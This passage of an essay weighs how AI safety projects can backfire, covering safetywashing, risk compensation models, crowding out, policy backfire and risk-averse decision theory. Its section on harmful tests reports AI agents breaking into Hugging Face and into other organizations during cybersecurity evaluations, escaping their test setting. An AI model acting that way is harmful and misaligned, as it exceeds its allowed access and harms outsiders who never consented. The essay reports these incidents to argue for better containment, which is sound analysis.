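These correlations also go out of date. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, and one of its older robustness tests may once have measured something distinct from general capability. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the figures as training methods change. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that, whichever models are tested, more reliable object recognition may do more harm if the system's owner uses it for mass surveillance.

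The study supports the claim that a safety score can improve without any special progress on safety, but it did not test whether regulators or managers then take more risk. A more immediate problem for funders may be that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. *Safetywashing* lists this as one of three sources of confusion between the two, along with companies' public relations and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research.

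### Spending the safety gain on speed

Even a real safety improvement can lead people to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster because the car has a seatbelt. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

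The post also has a simple model in which safety work increases the risk. A single developer decides how capable an AI system to deploy. Call the capability C, measured by how much the developer benefits if nothing goes wrong, and the amount of safety work S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety work. The developer values having no AI at all at k, with a catastrophe at zero. Its expected payoff is

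(k + C) × e^(−C/S)

which is highest when C = S − k, provided that S is larger than k. If S is smaller, the developer deploys nothing. Putting the best choice of C back into the formula gives a survival chance of e^(k/S − 1). When k is positive, that chance *falls* as safety work increases. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen | Risk of catastrophe | Capability chosen, if it cannot exceed 3 | Risk of catastrophe |
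|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

A technology that is too dangerous to use poses no risk, because nobody deploys it. If safety work then makes it just safe enough to be worth deploying, the risk rises sharply. The post compares this to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

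In this model, safety work raises the risk if the developer prefers having no AI to a catastrophe, has enough safety work to make deployment worthwhile, and is still holding back capability for fear of an accident. In the last two columns, the developer has reached the limit of what it can build or use. Fear of an accident no longer holds back capability, so more safety work makes the system safer.

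A developer who accepts a higher risk gets something in return, so the outcome is not automatically worse. Few people, for example, would give up flying to eliminate plane crashes. With AI, however, a developer may gain most of the benefit while everyone bears the risk.

Competition can make the problem worse. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers who race each other and divide their computing power between performance and safety. The probability of winning is a developer's share of the total performance. Performance and safety follow these rules:

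performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so they improve only when α is larger than θβ.

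Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and found that, when the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the risk of disaster starts at 10%. With θ at 1.5, doubling spending on both safety and performance raises the risk to about 11.7%, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety spending removes. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling lowers the risk to about 8.5%.

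In that model the price of computing power falls, which helps both safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool based on related work by Trager and others, starts from a safety breakthrough instead. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company, yet several years later the systems are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool, explains how this can happen in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Each company could use the breakthrough to be safer at the same level of performance, but it uses it to improve performance and beat its rivals.

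Total risk rises only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation, which created the tool, calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. It is more plausible that competition uses up part or all of the improvement.

One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that the problem applied to AI, because compensation requires developers to be holding back a lot for the sake of safety, and the reader did not think they were. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't lead them to speed up, so faster development won't offset its benefits. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, a conclusion Modeling Cooperation also draws. A funder who expects developers to be fairly careful should worry more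 about compensation and prefer large safety improvements to small ones.

### Crowding out better work

A project can also do harm by replacing something better. It may hire the person who would have run a stronger project, use the last of a funder's budget, or persuade others that somebody is already dealing with a problem. In Karnofsky's example, an exciting technique leads people to drop a better one. Christiano admits that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others. The loss in that case was time they could have spent on other approaches.

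AI companies may also do less safety work themselves when outsiders do more. *Notes on risk compensation* considers this possibility separately from the decision to build something more capable. If a company wants a certain level of safety and a charity pays for half of it, the company can cut its own spending by that amount, so the charity subsidizes the company without making its AI safer.

A project that displaces other work reduces total safety only if it is worse than the work it replaces. If the new team does identical work, the net effect is about zero and the funder has wasted the money. The harm becomes serious when a field treats a problem as taken care of but the people working on it are not very good. Evidence of this is hard to find because nobody can observe a project that never started. A neglected problem has fewer competent people waiting to work on it, so there are fewer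 to displace, but losing any one of them does more harm.

### Policy that backfires

Policy work can do harm in more obvious ways. A badly written law can impose burdens without making anything safer. Rules can concentrate power by favoring a few companies, or make AI easier to misuse by spreading it more widely. Restrictions aimed at another country might worsen relations between great powers. A campaign can tie its cause to one political party and lead the other to oppose measures it might have supported.

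Karnofsky has argued that most things that involve policy push it one way or another, and so have a high chance of being net negative. He extends this to technical research, because policymakers respond to how solvable the alignment problem looks. He has also mentioned stories of people who did good safety work but annoyed the wrong person.

The evidence for most of these harms is anecdote and analogy, but the model by Jensen and colleagues gives a more precise example. Suppose a government wants AI to be safer and offers cheap computing power to one developer. A large enough subsidy works because it puts the developer so far ahead that rivals can hardly compete, leaving it free to concentrate on safety, but a small one can make matters worse by intensifying the race. When the favored developer was only somewhat more concerned about safety than its competitors, the subsidy often reduced safety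 overall.

The argument over ChatGPT raised a similar uncertainty. The critic feared that drawing Google and Microsoft into the race would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome regulation, because they can pay for compliance more easily than small rivals. Such regulation might slow AI down while protecting the dominant companies, and whether that is a success depends on how one weighs the two dangers Toner described.

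Leaving policy alone can also do harm, since companies lobby whether or not safety advocates do, and a subject can become partisan without the advocates' involvement. A policy project should therefore be compared with what other people would do without it, which may be quite bad. This argument supports policy work in general, but it gives little reason to think a particular bill is safe when nobody has worked out its effects.

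### Tests that hurt outsiders

Developers test AI systems to find dangerous abilities before the systems harm anyone. In 2026, some of those tests themselves caused harm.

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. That month, the AI company Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

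These cases are better evidence than anything above, because the harm happened and came from particular tests. They are a stronger argument against careless testing than against testing in general. An evaluator who keeps the system away from real networks can probably get much of the same information without putting anyone else at risk.

It is harder to say whether the July tests were net negative. They showed that an AI system can get out of a test and into other organizations' computers, which people needed to know. But Hugging Face and the other organizations had not agreed to bear the harm. Funders of evaluations should probably budget for secure containment, even when it makes the test much more expensive.

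### The other heavy tail

The Hugging Face attack was serious but limited. The case for accepting frequent failure depends on the worst failures being limited too, and Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, doubt that they generally are. That case also assumes that a few interventions do far more good than the rest. This gives the distribution of results a heavy right tail, meaning that extremely good results are more common than they would be on a bell curve. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the arguments for a heavy right tail also support a heavy left tail, in which a few interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures.

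One of these arguments is that an intervention's effect is usually the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them. Multiplying many independent factors produces very unequal results, which explains why some effects are huge. But a product of positive numbers is always positive, so the argument supports expecting very harmful effects only if something can reverse the sign. This is plausible in AI safety, where an organization that influences many people does great harm if its main idea is wrong.

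The argument from crowding out explains the reversal more directly. Suppose a project aims at something enormously valuable. There is some chance, perhaps small, that a more competent person would have succeeded at it but stays away because the project already exists. In that case, if the project fails, the loss is as large as the value its success would have had.

For example, the bold grant seems to change nothing 60% of the time. Suppose that 7 of those 60 percentage points are cases where it prevented someone else from achieving the 100 units of good it was aiming for. Its expected value would then fall from 7 to zero, but those cases would look like harmless failures to an evaluator because nothing visible went wrong.

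A heavy left tail can also make a whole class of projects net negative even if almost all of them do good, as Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. He had suggested that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member, which is reasonable if the worst members merely waste money. But if 94 of 100 projects do 1 unit of good each, five do 20 units each and one does 300 units of harm, the total is 94 + 100 − 300 = −106, an average of about −1 per project. A funder who reviewed 50 of them at random would have an even chance of missing the harmful one, and would then conclude that projects of this kind never do harm.

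How likely AI safety work is to cause large harms remains disputed. Christiano argues that large effects seldom happen by accident, which is a reason to expect large harms to be less likely than large benefits, at least outside politics and biosecurity. People who disagree often point to the founding of leading AI companies by people worried about AI, which had large effects, though whether they were good or bad overall is contested.

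Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that if some projects are disastrous, preventing one of them is extremely valuable, whether or not the two tails are equally heavy. In the example, persuading the founder of the worst project to stop would be worth 300 units, more than the other ninety-nine projects achieve together.

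## When a wide spread of outcomes helps and when it hurts

Outcomes have a very wide spread if a few AI safety projects do enormous good and a few do enormous harm. Whether a funder should mind the spread depends on how much value each possible result has. If value rises in proportion to the result, spread makes no difference for a given average. If all that matters is reaching a threshold, a funder should usually want more spread when the expected result is below the threshold and less when it is above. The answer also changes if people can make many bets or stop a project that is going wrong.

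### When every point counts the same

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. One project would certainly add one percentage point to that chance. Another would add four points or take away two, with equal odds. If 1,000 worlds tried the first project, about 510 would survive. If 1,000 worlds tried the second, 500 would have a 54% chance and 500 would have a 48% chance, so about 270 + 240 = 510 would survive.

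The payoff here is linear because each percentage point is worth the same, whatever the starting level. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore be indifferent between the two projects, even though the second makes things worse half the time. People who give bad outcomes extra weight will still prefer the guaranteed percentage point, but because of their attitude to risk.

If each unit of good is worth as much as the last, only expected value matters for the two grants as well. The bold grant's expected value is 7, and its variance of 981 is no reason to accept or reject it.

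### When only reaching the line counts

A bill that wins 49% of the votes usually fails just as completely as one that wins 10%. Its payoff has a threshold, and so does the payoff in most sports, where losing by one point is still losing. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, derived a simple rule for such games. A team should choose the strategy that gives the highest value of

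Z = average lead ÷ standard deviation of the lead

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and a team that expects to lose has a negative average lead. The rule works when enough independent plays remain for the final margin to follow a bell curve.

A team that expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10, has a 16% chance of winning. A riskier style of play would make its average result 2 points worse but double the standard deviation. The team would then expect to lose by 12, but its chance of winning would rise to 27%. The same change would lower the chance of winning for a team that expects to win by 10.

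| Expected position with normal play | Chance of winning with normal play | Chance of winning with risky play |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 84% | 66% |
| level | 50% | 46% |
| 2 points behind | 42% | 42% |
| 10 points behind | 16% | 27% |
| 40 points behind | 0.003% | 1.8% |

The risky style raises a team's chance of winning when the team is more than 2 points behind. A team that is 10 behind gains eleven percentage points. A team that is 40 behind multiplies its chance by more than 500 but gains less than two percentage points. In absolute terms, a team that is far behind gains less from gambling than one that is moderately behind.

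Skinner's worked examples suggest that the right amount of risk depends on the size of the deficit. If a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, shooting only threes instead of only twos lowers its expected score by a tenth but raises the variance by about 90%. Against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-point shots, the switch improves the team's chance of winning when it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

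In another example, a football team can choose a run that gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards 25% of the time, or a very long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The run gains the most on average (2.7 yards) and the long pass the least (1 yard). With ten plays left, the team should run if it needs fewer than 28 yards, throw short passes if it needs between 28 and 49, and try the long pass only if it needs more than 49. Skinner warns that the 49-yard figure is less accurate, because one successful long pass can be enough. Still, a team that is somewhat behind should take moderate risks and try the riskiest play only when it has no better option.

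A single funder of AI safety work rarely determines the overall outcome. Suppose the field is expected to fall 10 points short of success, with a standard deviation of 10, and a project is equally likely to add a point or take one away. If the project's effect is independent of everything else, it raises the overall standard deviation only to about 10.05 and the chance of success from 15.9% to 16.0%. A certain gain of a twentieth of a point would raise the chance of success by the same amount. So even if AI safety has a threshold and is well short of it, an ordinary grant has a nearly linear payoff and should be judged by its average effect. The threshold argument for taking risks applies to actors large enough to change the spread of the whole outcome, such as a government or a leading AI company.

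A funder can also easily count the threshold twice. Suppose they estimate that a project would, on average, lower humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. That estimate already includes how the project's spread of outcomes affects the chance of reaching the threshold, so being far below the threshold is not a reason to fund the project.

### One large bet or many small ones

If many plays remain, even an underdog should mostly maximize its average score. Skinner explains that the expected difference between the teams grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. An underdog is therefore more likely to win a short game than a long one. A weak team has nearly an even chance of outscoring a strong team in any given minute, but almost no chance of beating it over seven games.

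The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a gambler bets at even money until she reaches a target or goes broke. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two ways of playing. In bold play, she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In timid play, she stakes one unit each time.

Suppose she has 25 units and needs 100. Bold play takes her there if she wins twice in a row, so her chance is p², where p is the chance of winning a single bet. With one-unit bets and q = 1 − p, her chance is

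((q/p)^25 − 1) ÷ ((q/p)^100 − 1)

as long as p is not exactly one half. The results for three values of p, with five-unit bets added for comparison, are:

| Chance of winning each bet | One-unit bets | Five-unit bets | Bold play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00003% | 3% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 99% | 65% | 30% |

At 45%, she loses an average of a tenth of a unit on each one-unit bet. Over hundreds of bets, she is unlikely to be lucky enough to make up for that, so she should bet as few times as possible. At 55%, she gains a tenth of a unit on average, so she should reduce the influence of luck by betting one unit at a time. When the bets are fair, these strategies work equally well. According to *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal when the bets are unfavorable or fair, and Ross proved that one-unit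 bets are optimal when they are favorable or fair.

Timid play takes much longer, however. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, the formulas in Siegrist imply that reaching the target or going broke takes an average of about 743 one-unit bets, compared with 1.55 bets under bold play. A gambler who has time for only 74 bets cannot win 75 units one at a time, but bold play still gives her a 30% chance of reaching the target.

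For AI safety, the small bets are ordinary research papers, modest laws and better tests. They are favorable if they reduce the danger faster than progress in AI adds to it. Someone who thinks they do, and who expects to have decades to work, should want many careful projects. Someone who thinks the field falls a little further behind each year, or who expects very powerful AI within two years, has a reason to prefer a few large ones. These two people might want to fund different projects even if they agree about every project's prospects.

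They should also disagree about the value of delay. At 55%, extra time can raise the gambler's chance from 30% to 99%, but at 45% it can't raise her chance above the 20% she could get from two quick bets. A policy that slows AI down is therefore worth more to people who trust ordinary safety work to make progress than to people who think only a long shot can succeed.

The comparison has limits. The gambler's odds are the same for large and small bets, but an ambitious AI safety project may have worse odds than a modest one. She can lose only her own money, while a failed project can also damage other projects' chances. A funder also has to estimate the odds, which the gambler knows, and people who are eager to try something dramatic have a motive to conclude that small steps are hopeless.

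### When someone can stop the project

The gambler has to live with the result of every bet, but a funder can sometimes do better by starting small and dropping projects that begin to do harm.

Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so its expected value is zero. If a free trial would reveal which it will do, the funder can continue in the good case and stop in the bad one, which raises the expected value to 5. If the possible outcomes were 20 units of good or 20 of harm, the expected value with a trial would be 10. A wider spread helps when the funder can stop, because the funder keeps the larger gains and avoids the larger losses. Economists call the value of being able to stop "option value".

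A trial can rescue the version of the bold grant whose failures do 40 units of harm, which has an expected value of −2. Suppose a pilot catches two of every three harmful cases before they do any damage, so that the chance of harm falls from 30% to 10%. The expected value becomes

0.10 × 100 − 0.10 × 40 = 6

Without the pilot, the funder would have refused the grant and gained nothing, so the pilot is worth running if it uses up no more than 6 units, counting any loss from delay.

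A pilot can also raise false alarms. If it stopped half of the successes as well, the grant's expected value would be 5 − 4 = 1. If it stopped 60% of them, the expected value would be zero.

The more serious limit is that some harm happens before anyone can stop it. If the pilot does a fraction f of the full harm in the cases it catches, the expected value is 6 − 8f. The grant's expected value is therefore zero at f = 0.75. At f = 1, all the harm is done before anyone notices it, and the value is back to −2, minus the cost of the pilot.

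A pilot limits the risk of some projects more than others. The organizers of a fellowship can take ten people for a summer, see what they do next, and end the program if the results are poor. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method in biology cannot take it back. The founder of an AI company may be able to close it, but perhaps cannot stop the race it has started with its rivals. Even a test can come too late to prevent harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

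A right to stop also does little good if nobody will use it. A funder can stop paying for a project, but another funder may take over, and an organization with staff and a reputation has good reasons to keep going. It helps to decide beforehand what result would end the project and who would end it. A law can similarly be written to expire after three years unless legislators renew it, though an industry that has come to depend on the law may lobby to keep it.

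Waiting can also be irreversible, so a year-long pilot is a poor choice if the legislature votes in six months. But when the harm can be undone and the funder has time, a small trial keeps most of a bold project's potential benefit with much less of the danger. The funder should run one before deciding whether a large gamble is justified.

### Whether a losing side should take wild bets

A football team that is 30 points down with eight minutes left needs at least four touchdowns. A coach who cares only about winning should throw long, because short, safe passes would probably make the defeat less embarrassing but would not prevent it. Some people who think humanity is losing to AI favor risky AI safety interventions for the same reason.

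Even in football, a losing team doesn't always have good reason to gamble on a comeback. If the game is one of many in a season, the coach may prefer to rest the best players, since a tiny chance of winning may not be worth an injury. The threat of extinction is a much better reason to focus on a single outcome, but an action that raises the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point can still have downsides that outweigh the gain.

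In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay announcing a strategy of "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plausible plan for aligning very capable AI. When the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it still leaves it close to zero, which makes it hard to stay motivated. He proposed that people aim instead for dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and doubling them adds the same amount of dignity wherever they start. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that this gives people a goal they can achieve to any degree, unlike survival, which either happens or doesn't.

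Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with Yudkowsky about raising the odds but found his slogan depressing. He took an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit losses will almost always lose. The player does better to work out which unlikely draw would win and plan for it. Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more motivating name.

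A sure improvement meets both the dignity standard and the outs standard, since anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds. A gamble can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 2.5% or cut it to 0.1%. The average chance rises to 1.3%, but the average log odds fall by about as much as if the odds had been halved. The project therefore meets the outs standard but fails the dignity standard, read literally. This can happen because, below 50%, spreading out the possible chances of survival lowers the average log odds if the average chance stays the same.

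If survival is the goal, the right choice is to maximize its probability, and log odds give the wrong answer here. But that assumes the probability estimates are sound. One commenter defended dignity as a standard because people can more easily tell which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in death. When every plan looks like a 0% chance, people may choose better by judging dignity, which is rougher but easier to apply, than by trying to compare probabilities.

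The most persuasive objection to playing to one's outs is that, unlike a Magic player who knows which cards are in the deck, nobody in AI safety knows what the outs are. In the comments on Ladish's post, one reader urged people not to assume that the outs they know of are "a significant proportion of all outs". Someone who plays to the known outs may be destroying others without noticing. Another reader added that if one way to win is for the next few turns to go less badly than expected, ordinary good play will nearly always beat a gamble on one card.

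Suppose a drastic plan has a 2% chance of saving the world by itself, but it halves the chance of every other route to survival, perhaps by discrediting everyone who works on the problem. The plan helps only if the other routes' combined chance is below 4%. A person who sees no other routes will put that chance near zero and go ahead. But the estimate must include routes nobody has thought of, and a person in despair is likely to judge those poorly. Putting the total below 4% requires a great deal of confidence.

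The reader who raised the point about unknown outs also said it is much easier to do huge damage than to solve the problem. A slogan that inspires many people to look for good plans could therefore do harm if it persuades a few that they must do something dangerous. Ladish accepted the concern but thought the shortage of good plans was the bigger problem. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. He added that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is limited comfort, since the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

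Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that desperation does not make an extreme act work. He writes that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would find the next result. He therefore rejects violence by individuals and calls for an international treaty to keep the specialized chips used for large AI systems under supervision in a limited number of data centers.

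His argument applies to dramatic gambles generally. When success depends on reaching a threshold, a wide spread of outcomes helps only if some of them reach it. An action that can add at most 5 points does very little for a side that is 40 points behind, however drastic the action is. His claim about the 5% is less secure because it assumes that nobody would use the extra time well. Someone who expects safety research to progress steadily would value a partial slowdown.

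The case for wild bets generally suits a football coach far better than a funder of AI safety. The coach knows the score, the time left and what a touchdown is worth, and can lose at most one game, while a funder has to guess at the equivalents of all of these. Ladish's own advice holds up better than the slogan, because he warned against betting everything on one clever scheme and said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them. Funders can pay for that search in small amounts and can usually stop it if it goes wrong.

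## Risk aversion about the world and about one's own effect

A funder can dislike a wide spread of outcomes even when no threshold applies, sometimes because of diminishing returns. If a field badly needs one testing laboratory and would gain little from a second, one laboratory for certain is worth more than an even chance of two or none. A funder who chooses the certain option is still maximizing expected value.

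A person can be risk-averse in the strict sense even when every unit counts the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species exactly as much as the last. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally choose the first to avoid the risk of seeing none.

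People can be risk averse about how badly the world might go, or about their own contribution to it. The second attitude, called difference-making risk aversion, is a wish to avoid having done harm or having achieved nothing. It probably explains part of the appeal of projects that are "likely not net negative". The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices about a long shot at preventing a catastrophe, since fear of the catastrophe is a reason to try it and fear of wasting one's own efforts is a reason to do something else.

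### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that allows for people like Sheila. To score an option, start with its worst outcome, since the agent is certain to get at least that. Then go up the list of outcomes and add each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ, from worst to best:

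score = x₁ + r(P(at least x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, and a 10% chance as 1%. With this r, an option's score equals the average result of trying it twice independently and keeping the worse result. Sheila's certain 49 species score 49, and her gamble scores 0.25 × 100 = 25.

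A funder with difference-making risk aversion applies the formula to the difference a grant makes. With r(p) = p², the two grants score:

Safe grant: −1 + 0.95² × 2 = 0.8

Bold grant: −10 + 0.7² × 10 + 0.1² × 100 = −4.1

Their expected values are 0.9 and 7. Doing nothing scores zero, so this funder would refuse the bold grant even if there were nothing else to fund. The formula increases the bold grant's expected harm from 3 units to 5.1, but most of the change comes from reducing its expected good from 10 units to 1.

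### Refusing to improve the world

Suppose each of two countries is equally likely to be the one that would handle advanced AI more carefully. A policy would move the leading developers from the first country to the second, and would also do a little good wherever they ended up.

| | First country is careful | Second country is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the world without the policy | 10 | 0 |
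| Value of the world with the policy | 1 | 11 |
| Difference the policy makes | −9 | +11 |

Without the policy, the world has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10. With it, the world has an even chance of being worth 1 or 11. The policy stochastically dominates inaction, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But if the policy turns 0 into 11 and 10 into 1, the difference it makes is equally likely to be +11 or −9. A funder who applies r(p) = p² to that difference gives the policy a score of −9 + 0.25 × 20 = −4 and rejects it.

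The policy looks like a gamble because the funder measures it against what would have happened otherwise, even though it adds no risk to the world. If the funder applied the same r to the value of the world, the policy would score 3.5 and doing nothing 2.5, so the extra weight on bad outcomes is not the cause of the trouble.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) raise as their main objection to difference-making risk aversion that it can lead someone to reject a stochastically dominant option. They argue that a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world, so anyone who rejects such an option must have some other aim.

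In their example, neither option does any harm. If the agent does nothing, a coin toss will leave the world at 10 on heads or 0 on tails. The first option adds 10 either way, for a world worth 20 or 10. The second adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, for a world worth 10 or 20 + x. The second is better for the world whenever x is above zero. But an agent that applies r(p) = p² to the difference it makes scores the first option at 10 and the second at a quarter of 20 + x, so it rejects the second unless x is more than 20. If x is 19, for example, the agent chooses an even chance of 10 or 20 for the world over an even chance of 10 or 39.

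Groups of such agents can make choices that turn out worse, in every possible case, than others available to them. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does some small harm x, and a risky one, which has a one-half chance of saving four lives and otherwise saves none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. With r(p) = p², a risky project scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, so both agents play safe as long as x is below 1. If x is 0.9, together they achieve 2 × (2 − 0.9) = 2.2. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain. Greaves and colleagues find that aversion to unknown probabilities leads groups to the same kind of failure when people apply it to their own effect.

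Two more of their characters show how wanting to make a difference can differ from wanting a better world even without uncertainty. Jacinta jumps in to save a drowning child before a better-placed rescuer can, which is the same mistake the bystander made by pushing the paramedics aside. Jon hopes that a landslide is severe, because he would then save six people, although fourteen others would die. If it were less severe, he would save two and one would die. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened otherwise corrects Jacinta's mistake but not Jon's. His preference at least can't affect what he does, since he has no control over the landslide and should help either way.

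Their examples from philanthropy are more ordinary. Mustafa is choosing between two health charities for his $1,000, and he thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but he expects one charity to do slightly more good, so splitting also lowers the expected total. Evie believes that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value, but her money would almost certainly change nothing, and she is tempted to give to global health instead. Risk aversion supports splitting the money or giving to global health only if it concerns the donor's own effect.

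### The appeal to a meaningful life

The best defense of caring about one's own effect is that people want their lives to mean something. A donor who pays for malaria nets may save hundreds of children over a lifetime. A donor who gives the same money to prevent extinction will probably die having changed nothing, and may reasonably feel that the sacrifice was wasted. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this desire for meaning moves many donors, and they don't claim that acting on it is always wrong.

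They do doubt that it is coherent. Many of these donors see benevolence as what gives their lives meaning. If their way of choosing works against benevolence, it is odd for them to think it makes their lives more meaningful than real benevolence would.

That answer works well against someone who claims to be doing as much good as possible, but less well against a researcher choosing a career who openly wants some assurance that the work will matter. Greaves and colleagues allow for such mixed motives, since they conclude only that the preference is not purely benevolent. A foundation has less excuse, because its program officers' wish for meaningful lives is a poor reason to choose grants with worse prospects for the world. Its staff might still refuse the bold grant because they think causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it, but they would need to defend that view separately.

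### When caution about the world counts against survival

Risk aversion about the world respects stochastic dominance, but Pettigrew argues that it has an alarming implication. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column gives the weight each future receives under Buchak's theory if r(p) = p^1.5, the attitude of someone who would trade an even chance of 100 new bird species for a guarantee of about 35.

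| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times as likely. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes each of the other futures proportionally more likely. Its expected value is about a billion happy years, but its risk-weighted value is negative because the added chance of misery counts for more than the added chance of happiness. On these assumptions, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

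Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to people who are not risk averse. He imagines a lead hiker who must decide for a roped group whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight hikers would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back even though the majority would go on. If we should give extra weight to cautious people when our choices may harm others, and most people are risk averse, then everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future generations. He does not endorse this result and says he does not know what to conclude from it.

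His result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it depends more on how valuable the happy future is and how likely the long miserable one is. If art, science and similar goods made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the argument would fail for someone with r(p) = p^1.5, though not for somewhat more cautious people. The same person would also favor preventing extinction if the long miserable future had a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

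Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person has better options than extinction. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, so that the future is happy or middling instead. For a given reduction in the chance of misery, this is better than extinction whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that a painless end is not a realistic choice, and that the available means, such as wars and engineered diseases, would probably make a miserable future more likely as well.

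They also reject generalizing from the hikers to everyone. They suggest that the leader should turn back because people should not impose serious risks on others without consent, which is a simpler explanation than a duty to adopt the others' attitudes to risk. What people do now also affects who will exist later and how cautious those people will be, so there may be no settled future attitudes to adopt.

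These replies are convincing against working for extinction, but they don't answer a smaller point that matters more for AI safety. A cautious funder should ask whether a project improves the future or only makes it more likely that there is one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew notes that safety researchers might create "blueprints for bad actors" by imagining the most devastating uses of AI in order to prevent them. Work that lowers the risk of extinction but makes tyranny easier could be a bad bet for someone who is risk averse about the world, even if its expected value is positive.

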